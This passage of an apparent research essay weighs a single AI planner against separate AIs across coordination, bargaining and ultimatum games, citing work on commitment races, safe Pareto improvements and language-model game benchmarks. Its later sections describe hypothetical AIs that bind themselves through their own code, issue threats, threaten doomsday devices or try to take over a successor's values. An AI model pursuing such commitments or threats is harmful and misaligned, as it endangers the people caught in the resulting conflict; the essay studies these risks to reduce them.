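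Suppose a device chooses with equal probability between three outcomes: both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second does. Each driver learns only its own instruction. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving yields an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and going straight yields (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the driver obeys. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so it also obeys, because going straight yields 7 and swerving yields 6. Each driver's expected payoff is 5.

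A planner in control of both cars would make both swerve every time, for 6 each. No signal can match that, because a driver who was sure the other would swerve would go straight. Under the best signal that the drivers would obey voluntarily, both swerve half the time and each gets an average of 5.25, by a formula from Forges and Ray. Control therefore gains each driver 0.75, but an enforceable contract to swerve would gain them just as much. In Bach or Stravinsky, control adds nothing to the total, because the coin flip already achieves the maximum of 3.

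Players could also commit to a device's choice before they learn what it is. Forges and Ray describe a game whose only equilibrium gives each player 3, while a device gives each an average of 4 if both players commit to it. In an experiment with very similar games, fewer than 10% of pairs accepted the device. About 70% of the subjects accepted a lottery with the same odds when the decision was theirs alone, so the odds alone can't explain the refusals. Reluctance to depend on another player may be part of the reason.

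### Stag hunts and confidence

In a stag hunt, both players prefer the same equilibrium, but it is also the riskier one. In one version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, unlike in the earlier version, where two hare hunters competed. If the other hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag yields 4p on average and hunting hare yields 3. So a hunter should hunt stag only if p is above 0.75.

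The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named the two equilibria, and *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) uses their terms. The payoff-dominant equilibrium pays both players more, and here it is the one where both hunt stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a player who is equally likely to choose either action. Against such a player, hunting stag yields 2 on average and hunting hare yields 3, so hunting hare is risk-dominant.

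Hunting stag is riskier in larger groups. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game for any number of players, with a safe choice that gives a fixed payoff and a risky one that gives more as more players choose it. Suppose the safe choice gives 3, and hunting stag gives 4 if all eleven hunters turn up and nothing otherwise. If each of the others turns up independently with probability r, hunting stag is better only if r¹⁰ is above 0.75, so r must be above about 97%. A planner that controlled every hunter would not face this uncertainty.

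Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight experiments with 970 subjects. In the treatments equivalent to the 4, 3, 0 game, 60% of subjects chose the stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth. By the eighth round, everyone hunted stag in some sessions and nobody did in others, so the payoffs alone don't determine whether a group will reach the better equilibrium. Across all the games, subjects chose the stag more often when it required less confidence in the other player, but neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicted behaviour reliably. *To Catch a Stag* (Jagau, 2024) found that payoff dominance and risk dominance each have their own effect on choices.

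### What communication fixes

Talking helps a lot when the only obstacle is that players lack confidence in each other. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports a 1992 experiment by the economist Russell Cooper and colleagues, in which the safe choice paid 800 whatever the other player did, and the risky choice paid each player 1,000 if both made it. In the second half of the session, pairs reached the better outcome 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could announce an intention, and 90% when both could.

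The safe payoff in that game doesn't depend on the other player, so a hare hunter has no reason to lie. In the earlier version, though, a hare is worth more when the other player hunts stag, so a hare hunter gains by persuading the other to do that. Aumann argued in 1990 that promises in such games carry no information, because a player would say "stag" whatever it planned to do.

Charness tested this with games in which a player who chose the safe option got 70 if the other did too and 80 otherwise, while the joint risky choice paid 90 each. With one written message, pairs reached the better outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. But when senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) also found that promises were unreliable in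 a similar game. Charness reports that its subjects announced the risky choice 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages.

Messages had almost no effect on cooperation in a prisoners' dilemma. In Charness's control sessions, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only about one in ten of those promises led to cooperation.

Communication is also less effective when the players don't share the gain. *Communication in stag hunt games* (Agranov, 2024) compared a symmetric stag hunt with one that had the same total payoff but in which only one player gained from the efficient outcome.

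| How often pairs reached the efficient outcome | No messages | One player sends a message | Both send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players gain | 20% | 90% | 51% |
| Only one player gains | 2% | 27% | 28% |

Players in the unequal game mostly acted on the messages they received, but far fewer messages proposed the efficient outcome. In the symmetric game, one message worked better than two. Cooper's team had found the reverse, so it is unclear which works better in general.

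The subjects in all these experiments were people, who could only guess whether a message was sincere. AIs that can read each other's code might be able to check, which could bring p close to 1. But they would still have to choose an equilibrium. If everyone ignores messages, nobody gains by listening to them, so the bad equilibrium remains possible even when players can talk freely.

### Are most prisoners' dilemmas really coordination games?

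Abram Demski argues in *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that coordination is the usual problem and that true prisoners' dilemmas are rare. In his view, most real dilemmas repeat, or the players have reputations, contracts or some insight into each other's thinking. Any of these can make cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, so the game resembles a stag hunt, which has one good equilibrium and one bad one.

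This holds for repeated play. Suppose each player in the usual prisoners' dilemma chooses once, at the start, between grim trigger and always defecting. With a discount factor γ of 0.75, the discounted average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Own strategy | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 3 | 0.75 |
| Always defect | 2 | 1 |

This is a stag hunt in which choosing grim trigger corresponds to hunting the stag. Grim trigger is worth choosing if the other player will choose it with probability above (1 − γ)/(3γ − 1), which is 20% here. At γ = 0.6 the threshold is 50%, and at γ = 0.5 a player would have to be certain that the other will choose it. Dal Bó and colleagues cite experiments on repeated games in which cooperation rates varied with this kind of threshold. But the simplification leaves out every other strategy, and Demski's next step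 depends on those.

Patient players can sustain many efficient patterns of play, some of which favour one player over another. Alice could demand to defect every third round while Bob always cooperates, and threaten to defect forever if he refuses. With the usual payoffs, she would average about 3.67 per round and Bob 2, which is still more than the 1 he would get if both always defected. Bob could make the same demand of Alice. If both insist, they end up defecting forever, though both would have preferred either deal. Demski concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems, and that fairly weak enforcement is often enough once the parties have agreed on a solution.

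One reader tested the claim on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoners' dilemma. Climate negotiations, relationships and the nuclear arms race fitted Demski's description well. Advertising did not, because competing companies generally aren't allowed to collude, so they can't easily agree to spend less. An athlete's decision about doping looked like a prisoners' dilemma with an enforcer, but negotiating the doping rules looked like a choice among equilibria, so the reader counted doping as a fourth fit. One person's judgement of five cases can't establish what "most" dilemmas are like.

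Another reader objected that players who know which round is the last will defect in it, which removes their reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that cooperation can still be an equilibrium when the end is uncertain. When the number of rounds is known but very large, cooperation is close enough to an equilibrium that slightly erratic players can settle on it.

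Her reply applies to long relationships with no fixed end, which probably include most lasting dealings between AIs, but not to a surprise attack that leaves no one to retaliate. An arms race can therefore be a coordination problem while both sides are building weapons and negotiating limits, and a prisoners' dilemma when one of them could win by striking first. Where Demski is right, the argument for a singleton depends less on its power to punish cheats and more on its ability to settle which agreement everyone will follow.

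### Getting out of a bad convention

A convention can hold without promises or enforcement. *The Stag Hunt* takes an example from David Hume, in which two men row a boat together without having promised each other anything. A harmful convention can be just as stable. Aumann and Sorin (1989) give a game in which both players get 2 if they both choose one option, 1 if they both choose the other, and 0 if they choose differently. Their interests are identical, yet both choosing the worse option is an equilibrium.

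Suppose a large population of AIs has settled on the worse option, such as an outdated data protocol, and its members meet in random pairs. An AI that switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. Once a share x of the population has switched, the better option yields 2x on average and the old one yields 1 − x, so switching is better if x is above one third. A singleton would have to move just over a third of the population, and the rest would then switch in their own interest. In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, it would have to move more than three quarters.

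Separate AIs could sometimes do this themselves. Each could pledge to switch on a set date if enough others pledged too, and would lose nothing if too few did. A group that would gain from the switch could also compensate early movers for their temporary losses. But someone has to propose one scheme and reach enough of the population with it, which is easier for a single authority than for thousands of agents with rival proposals.

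Whether one temporary intervention is enough depends on why the population was stuck. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli distinguishes groups that history has trapped in a bad equilibrium from groups that keep returning to it because their members dislike risk. A single intervention could free the first kind of group, but the second would drift back. Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that risk attitudes affected choices in two-player stag hunts, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. In some games, Baumann's learning agents kept cooperating after he switched off the planning agent, which also suggests that a temporary intervention can sometimes be enough.

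A convention is harder to change when some members prefer it. Those who profit from the old protocol won't pledge to leave it, and Agranov's results suggest that even those who would neither gain nor lose from the change may not cooperate. A singleton could override them, but the change would not benefit everyone unless the winners compensated the losers. Demski also gives a warning that applies to any authority with this power. Once everyone has adopted a solution, people tend to treat alternatives as the enemy, which makes it harder to find a better one later.

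### Disagreement about the signal

The fair coin solved Bach or Stravinsky only because Alexis and Beverley had agreed to use it. Following a coin with any other bias is also a correlated equilibrium. For example, a coin that lands on Bach three times in four gives Alexis 1.75 and Beverley 1.25. They therefore have to agree on a coin, just as they would otherwise have to agree on a concert. If each follows a separate fair coin, they meet only half the time and expect 0.75 each, which is less than either would get by always giving in to the other.

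Communication may only shift the dispute to who gets to speak. Charness notes that a message from one player should settle this kind of game easily, but that the outcome depends on who sends it. Simultaneous messages are much more likely to clash. Alexis could also commit irrevocably to Bach before the toss, leaving Beverley with no better choice than to follow. Clifton warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may race to make such commitments. If Alexis and Beverley each commit to their own favourite at the same time, both get 0.

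A singleton could end the dispute by naming one coin. If neither player had yet made a commitment, it would need very little power, because each player does best by obeying once they expect the other to obey. Both must recognise the same authority, but a respected standards body could fill that role as well as a dominant AI. An authority would need real power to stop a player from committing in advance or holding out. If the game repeats, Beverley might go to Stravinsky alone tonight and accept 0 in the hope of a better coin next month, and an authority that could only recommend a coin could not prevent this.

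A fair coin is an obvious choice here because the game is symmetric. If Alexis cared ten times as much about the music as Beverley did, they might disagree about what odds would be fair, and a singleton would need its own standard to choose between their views.

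## Ultimatum games: dividing a surplus without losing it

Disagreement about what is fair is the central problem in the ultimatum game. Every accepted split of the 100 is Pareto-optimal, so waste occurs only if the responder refuses. A planner could prevent a refusal by imposing a split, but Pareto optimality is no basis for choosing which one.

Adding up the payoffs doesn't help the planner choose a split either, because every accepted split totals 100. If the planner valued each unit the proposer received even 1% more than a unit the responder received, it would maximise the total by giving the proposer everything.

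### Two rules for choosing a split

The best-known rule for choosing a split is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950 and which is separate from Nash equilibrium. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point. If they are dividing 100, both get nothing without a deal, and the first party's share is x, the product is x(100 − x). This is largest at x = 50, so the rule picks 50–50.

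If the first party can get 20 without a deal, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x). This is largest at x = 60, so the rule gives a 60–40 split, and each party gains 40 over its disagreement payoff. Measuring one party's payoffs on a different scale multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change the split.

A rival rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. It gives the same splits in both of these examples, but the two rules differ when one party can't use the whole amount. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of computing capacity, the second can use at most 50, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution is still 50–50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each AI two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 units for the first and 33 for the second.

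Both answers are defensible. Supporters of the Nash solution can argue that the cap only removes deals the rule would not have picked, so it shouldn't change the result. Supporters of the other rule can argue that the party with more to gain should get more. But if each AI insists on the rule that favours it, they demand about 67 and 50, which together exceed the surplus.

Because the Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, a party can also gain by making threats. If the first party has no alternative but can credibly threaten to leave the second party 20 worse off than before, the product is x(120 − x), and the first party again gets 60.

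### Commitment races

A responder that cares only about its own share would accept an offer of 1 out of 100. It would do better to bind itself in advance to refuse anything under 60, as long as the proposer finds out before making an offer. The proposer then does best to offer 60 and keep 40. But the proposer has the same incentive. If it binds itself first to keep 60, the responder does best to accept 40. If each binds itself before learning that the other has, their demands total 120 and both get nothing.

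The risk remains even if each side can verify the other's commitments, because verification takes time. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each AI could include an escape clause that drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but it may leave the clause out because it expects others to exploit it by demanding more.

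Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent makes threats when it expects them to work, and gives in to credible threats unless it is worried enough about its reputation. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. The order depends on what the agents know about each other rather than on clock time, so an agent that can predict another's commitment before making its own is in the weaker position, even if the two have never met.

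More thought would help an AI choose a better commitment, but waiting gives others time to commit first. Kokotajlo worries that AIs will therefore make commitments while they still know little about the world or each other. In his example, two AIs each resolve, only in self-defense, to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. They meet years later and end up in all-out war.

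One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself much more easily than a person can, by altering its code, and that its victims might find it harder to retaliate. He also says he isn't certain the problem is big. In April 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid such races. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

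### Why greater intelligence may not be enough

Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that even superintelligent agents may fail to reach a deal. His example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to a nuclear war that they would have regarded as a catastrophe. Torges thinks that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed peace, because they could have worked out every Pareto-optimal agreement and still disagreed about which one to choose.

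He applies this to an ultimatum game over territory, in which a refusal leads to war. A responder committed to rejecting unfair offers is harder to exploit, but it might refuse even when it knows that war will follow. An AI could acquire such a commitment in a training environment that resembles evolution, or by imitating people, as language models do. Its overseers could also build one in to strengthen its bargaining position.

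AIs from different developers may therefore have different standards, much as people from different societies do. Torges cites research in which average offers in the ultimatum game were usually 42% to 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies have found less cooperation in games between people from different cultures than between people from the same culture. He considers this weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

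Agreeing on a bargaining rule first may not settle the matter, even for advanced AIs, because any rule favours one side. In the computing-capacity example, choosing the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule instead of the Nash solution moves about 17 units from the second AI to the first. The AIs would therefore have to bargain over the rule, and then perhaps over how to choose it. Torges describes these as "incompatibility problems all the way down". He thinks many advanced AIs may be reasonable enough to deliberate about which principles both could accept, but he doubts that their training is guaranteed to select for this.

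The argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but not how often superintelligent agents would fail to agree. AIs with similar training might share a standard for dividing the surplus, and agents that fail to agree can often try again. Torges points out that they may not get another chance if their weapons are destructive enough or their commitments are irrevocable. Private information, such as whether a threat is a bluff, also makes failure more likely.

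### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can protect itself from exploitation without refusing every offer it considers unfair. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He used a four-round prisoners' dilemma. In each round, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over the four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

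Suppose your opponent will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided you cooperate in all four. You would get 9, more than the 8 from steady defection, and your opponent would get 14. But if you accept, anyone who can read your code will offer you only this deal, so Yudkowsky concludes that you should refuse.

But the other player may sincerely believe that a fair result gives you 11 and itself 13. Accepting that would reward agents for adopting views of fairness that suit them, while refusing any deal would leave both players with 8. Yudkowsky suggests you could accept an outcome of 10 for you and 11 for the other player. Both do better than 8, but the other player gets less than the 12 it would get under the deal you consider fair, so it gains nothing from its different view. In general, you accept a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would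 under one you consider fair.

In the ultimatum game, a responder can follow this rule by accepting low offers only some of the time. Suppose the responder thinks 50 is fair, and the proposer offers 40, keeping 60. If the responder accepts with probability q, the proposer expects 60q. This is less than 50 if q is below 5/6, or about 83%, so the responder accepts with a probability just below that. The table gives this limit, at which the proposer expects exactly 50, for several offers.

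| Offer to the responder | Limit on the probability of acceptance | Responder's expected share | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 83.3% | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 71.4% | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 10 | 55.6% | 5.6 | 44.4 |

If the responder accepts the offer of 40 with probability 0.82, the proposer expects 49.2 and the responder 32.8. Together they expect 82, so an average of 18 out of 100 is wasted. A proposer that only wants more for itself, and knows the responder's rule, would offer 50 and avoid the waste. The loss occurs when the proposer believes that 40 is fair and won't offer more. In that case, a responder that always refused 40 would waste all 100 instead of an average of 18.

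The rule doesn't establish that 50 is the right standard. A responder that claimed 60 was fair could use the same method, accepting an offer of 50 with a probability just below 80%. A proposer concerned only with its own share would then offer 60, because keeping 40 for certain is slightly better than a chance of just under 80% of keeping 50. But a proposer that refuses to reward such claims can still offer 50. If the responder accepts with probability 0.79, each side gets 39.5 on average, which is only 0.5 less than the proposer would keep by conceding, but 20.5 less than the responder wanted. Yudkowsky therefore wants both sides to follow the rule, so that neither gains by shifting its idea of fairness in its own favour.

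The responder's acceptance probability also has to be low enough to make the proposer worse off after counting the proposer's other opportunities. A proposer that can take its offer of 40 to another responder after each refusal will eventually find one that accepts, and will keep 60. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a buyer who gets the same low price next door. If the proposer loses nothing by trying again, no positive probability is low enough.

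One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested wasting less by giving each player the share the other thinks it deserves. In the example, the responder thinks the proposer deserves 50 and the proposer thinks the responder deserves 40, so they would take those amounts and throw away 10. This is better for both than random refusal. But another commenter objected that the proposer would get 50 whatever it gave the responder, so it would have no reason to give 40 instead of nothing. A small penalty for unfairness would give it a reason.

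Yudkowsky's rule can also discourage commitment races, because a proposer that knows the responder's rule gains nothing by binding itself to offer 40. But a proposer that commits before learning the rule may be stuck with its demand. The responder must also be able to convince others that it will really refuse, since accepting is always better for it once the offer has been made. The rule assumes a standard of fairness too. Yudkowsky acknowledged that payoffs have no natural common scale and supposed that some "magical" definition of a fair outcome was available. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but left open which outcomes belong in the set.

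### Making failure less costly

Another approach is to accept that bargaining may fail and reduce the damage when it does. Clifton describes two countries disputing a territory they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each, the first country would win a war with probability 60%, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 to the second. If both trust a simulator that reproduces the odds, they can let a simulated war decide who gets the territory. Their expected payoffs rise to 60 and 40, because neither loses the 20 from fighting.

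This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a concept from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). In their model, each player delegates the game to a representative whose strategic abilities it trusts. The players don't know how the representatives will play, or even assign probabilities to it, so they look for a change in the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played. Replacing a real war with a simulated one can meet this condition if nobody changes their demands. Nothing changes when the representatives reach a deal, and both sides avoid the losses of a real war when they would have fought.

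The players can therefore keep making the same demands and agree only on what happens if those demands clash, without agreeing on a fair split. DiGiovanni's agenda gives another example, the surrogate goal. An AI builds a successor that keeps the AI's original goal but cares slightly more about something the AI itself has no stake in. An opponent then has reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead of the original one. If the successor is as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one, the opponent loses nothing by switching. Carrying out the new threat does no damage to the original goal.

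Both sides still have to want the change. One side may fear that the other will bargain harder once failure does less harm, or the two may insist on different improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) tackles these problems with programs that can read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants each choose one of three times for a meeting. The first slot gives their users 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both users get 0. This can happen when each assistant insists on its own user's favourite because it expects the other to yield.

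A renegotiation program adds a second stage:

1. The program contains a default way of bargaining, such as "always choose slot 1".
2. It reads the other program. If that program doesn't renegotiate, it follows its default.
3. If both programs renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would produce together.
4. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
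5. If the proposals match, the programs carry out the proposed outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

If both assistants insist on their favourites but propose slot 3 as the fallback, each user gets 1 instead of 0. To make a match more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. The programs then use a shared method to pick an efficient outcome from the overlap. The players must also agree on that method, but this is a pure coordination problem because they can adjust their sets so that neither loses by using the other's method.

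DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each player has reason to use a program of this kind. If all players do, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the scheduling game, those outcomes give the users 3 and 1 or 1 and 3, so each user is guaranteed at least 1. But the paper also proves that in games with some conflict of interest, players can hold beliefs that leave them with no more than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

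The guarantee doesn't help either player in the basic ultimatum game. A 100–0 split is Pareto-optimal, so the responder's lowest payoff in a Pareto-optimal outcome is 0, which it also gets by refusing. The same holds for the proposer. The guarantee matters when failing to agree is worse than giving in completely. If the war over the territory did 80 of damage to each side instead of 20, fighting would be worth −20 to the first country and −40 to the second, while giving up the territory would be worth 0. The guarantee would rule out those losses, but it wouldn't secure the surplus the countries were bargaining over.

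The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The players must know each other's payoffs, be able to read each other's programs exactly, and choose their programs independently. They must be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The guarantee also assumes that a player who expects the same payoff with or without renegotiation will choose to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's agenda says that the algorithm behind the guarantee needs reworking, because it offers a fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

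The fallback can raise demands before bargaining starts. An AI that expects a simulated war instead of a real one may demand 80 when it would otherwise have demanded 60, just as people may take more risks when they have insurance. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI should join only if its participation doesn't change the other side's demands. Checking this requires knowing what the other program would have demanded if the AI hadn't joined. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their developers might first make commitments that rule them out.

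Even a successful improvement can leave a bad outcome. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Renegotiation removes the device, which is better for both agents, but they still fight over the successor's values by trying to take over by other means.

### What a planner would change

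If a planner imposes the split, no one can refuse it. In the example with sincere disagreement, this saves the 18 that would otherwise be wasted on average. When incompatible commitments would have prevented a deal, it saves the whole 100, and when refusal would have led to war, it also avoids the losses from fighting. These savings are the strongest argument for a singleton in this game, because the methods separate AIs can use either waste part of the surplus or require them to agree on something in advance.

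A single AI planner has to choose how to split the surplus, and an even split can leave a party worse off than no deal. Suppose two parties are dividing 100, and without a deal one would get 60 and the other nothing. An even split would give the first party only 50. The Nash bargaining solution would give it 80 and the other 20, so each would get 20 more than it would without a deal.

The parties may also fight over who controls the planner or which rule it follows. Torges considers developers who build one joint AI to avoid conflict between separate ones. This removes the bargaining between AIs, but the developers still have to agree on how the joint AI will trade off their goals. He thinks they may find this easier than separate AIs would, because they know less about who would gain from each arrangement and are more inclined to avoid a catastrophe than to hold out for a larger share. The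 same uncertainty could also help the developers agree on compatible bargaining rules for separate AIs, so it isn't a reason to prefer a joint AI.

An enforcer might try to stay neutral by preventing commitment races and leaving the split to the parties. It would need close access to how the AIs work to stop them from binding themselves through their own code. Banning commitments would still influence the split, because the side making the offer would get almost everything unless the responder cared about fairness.

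## How current AI systems play these games

Researchers have run versions of these games with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of the experiments show how AIs behave when none can overrule the others. Hardly any put one AI in charge, so they provide less evidence about how a singleton would behave.

### Stories and bare payoffs

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes stories, each with the structure of a two-player game. A language model wrote them from risks listed in a public catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository. In one story, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival country faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

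Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 played the games. In the main results, each model played against itself, deciding separately for each side with no communication between them. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases.

| Game | Stories | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' dilemma | 490 | 47% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% | Claude Opus 4.5, 98% |
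| Chicken | 379 | 77% | Qwen3 8B, 36% | Claude Opus 4.5, 92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 80% | Qwen3 30B, 50% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 92% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 141 | 47% | GPT-5 Nano, 23% | Claude Opus 4.5, 68% |

The remaining 28 stories involved no conflict, and the models almost always got them right. Results varied widely around the averages, especially in the prisoners' dilemma, and more capable models did not consistently do better.

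The Bach or Stravinsky result matters most for the comparison with a singleton. Each model played against a copy of itself, yet the models coordinated only 47% of the time, slightly less often than if each player had tossed a coin. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed to match its copy's choice in about a third of the stories. Copies of one model therefore don't automatically act as a single decision-maker.

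When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of best outcomes fell by 6 percentage points on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

In the pure coordination games, the models succeeded partly because they tended to pick the option listed first, so two copies that saw the same list matched easily. Shuffling the order lowered the success rate by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

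The wording also affected cooperation. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best outcomes in the prisoners' dilemma and chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and play moved closer to Nash equilibrium. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for several models but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. When the researchers presented only the payoffs of a prisoners' dilemma, without a story, the models defected, which is the equilibrium action, about 91% of the time.

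Much of the cooperation in the stories therefore seems to come from their subjects, such as war or medical harm, rather than from a general willingness to cooperate. An AI that cooperates over weapons might still defect in a contract negotiation that looks like a maths problem.

### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the arrangements recommended by game theorists work for language models. It used the prisoners' dilemma and three related games, in which players can free-ride on a public good, betray an investor's trust or undercut each other's claims. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models.

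Without any special arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. In the *GT-HARMBENCH* stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 75% of prisoners' dilemmas and GPT-5.2 in 59%. The explicit payoffs and the instruction to maximise points probably explain much of the difference.

The researchers then added one arrangement at a time:

- **Repetition:** the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
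- **Reputation:** players changed partners each round but could see how a new partner had behaved. In one version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** players could hand their move to a program with a published rule.
- **Contracts:** players could agree to payments that depended on their actions.

For the last two, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which to use. Each model could still refuse to delegate or sign. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that score better.

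| Arrangement | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

This is good evidence that separate AIs can cooperate in a prisoners' dilemma without a planner. Self-interested models recovered most of the possible gain once they had enforceable contracts or a trusted mediator, and competition between models increased cooperation. But the experiment supplied perfect enforcement for free, and the models could see every payoff.

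Contracts also affected the models unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. Binding transfers can raise the total payoff and still leave one player with a poor share, as in Jackson and Wilkie's analysis of side payments.

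Cobben and colleagues also tried contracts and mediators, but only by describing them in the prompt. Across six models, the share of best outcomes was 62% with nothing added to the prompt, and describing a binding contract raised it by just 3 points. In the game of chicken, describing a contract raised crashes from 6% to 38%, because models that read that the other driver would swerve often went straight.

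A mediator that privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, to about 93%. That gain is too large to have come only from games in which following the recommendation was in a player's own interest, so many models must also have cooperated in a prisoners' dilemma when the mediator recommended it. If AIs kept following recommendations this reliably, a central adviser would not need the power to punish. But the result may reflect the models' tendency to follow their prompts, and an AI trained hard to win might lose that tendency.

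### Separate agents and central control

A clean test of the argument for a singleton would run the same game twice with the same model, once with one copy controlling every player and once with a separate copy for each. No published experiment seems to do this, although several come close.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares separate AIs with a computed planner. Four copies of one model each managed a household's electricity and could draw on a shared reserve that refilled over time. They couldn't communicate, and their only instruction was to keep their own supply going. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

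All three models preserved the reserve when their needs did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When needs exceeded that rate by 20%, the agents requested an average of 1.21 times what the reserve could replace, even though they could have cut their demand. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it refilled fastest, so the agents had less energy later.

The planner was an optimisation program that maximised the value of the service to the whole group. With a discount factor of 0.95, it kept the reserve going under the same conditions. The researchers calculated that four separate optimisers, each maximising only its own payoff, would also keep the reserve going with that discount factor, so the planner's success does not show that central control was necessary. The language models behaved more like optimisers that gave later rounds too little weight.

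Short-sightedness therefore caused the failure, and having four decision-makers was not enough to cause it. A single AI that was equally short-sighted might also have drained the reserve. The experiment didn't test this, because the planner was a calculation rather than one of the models.

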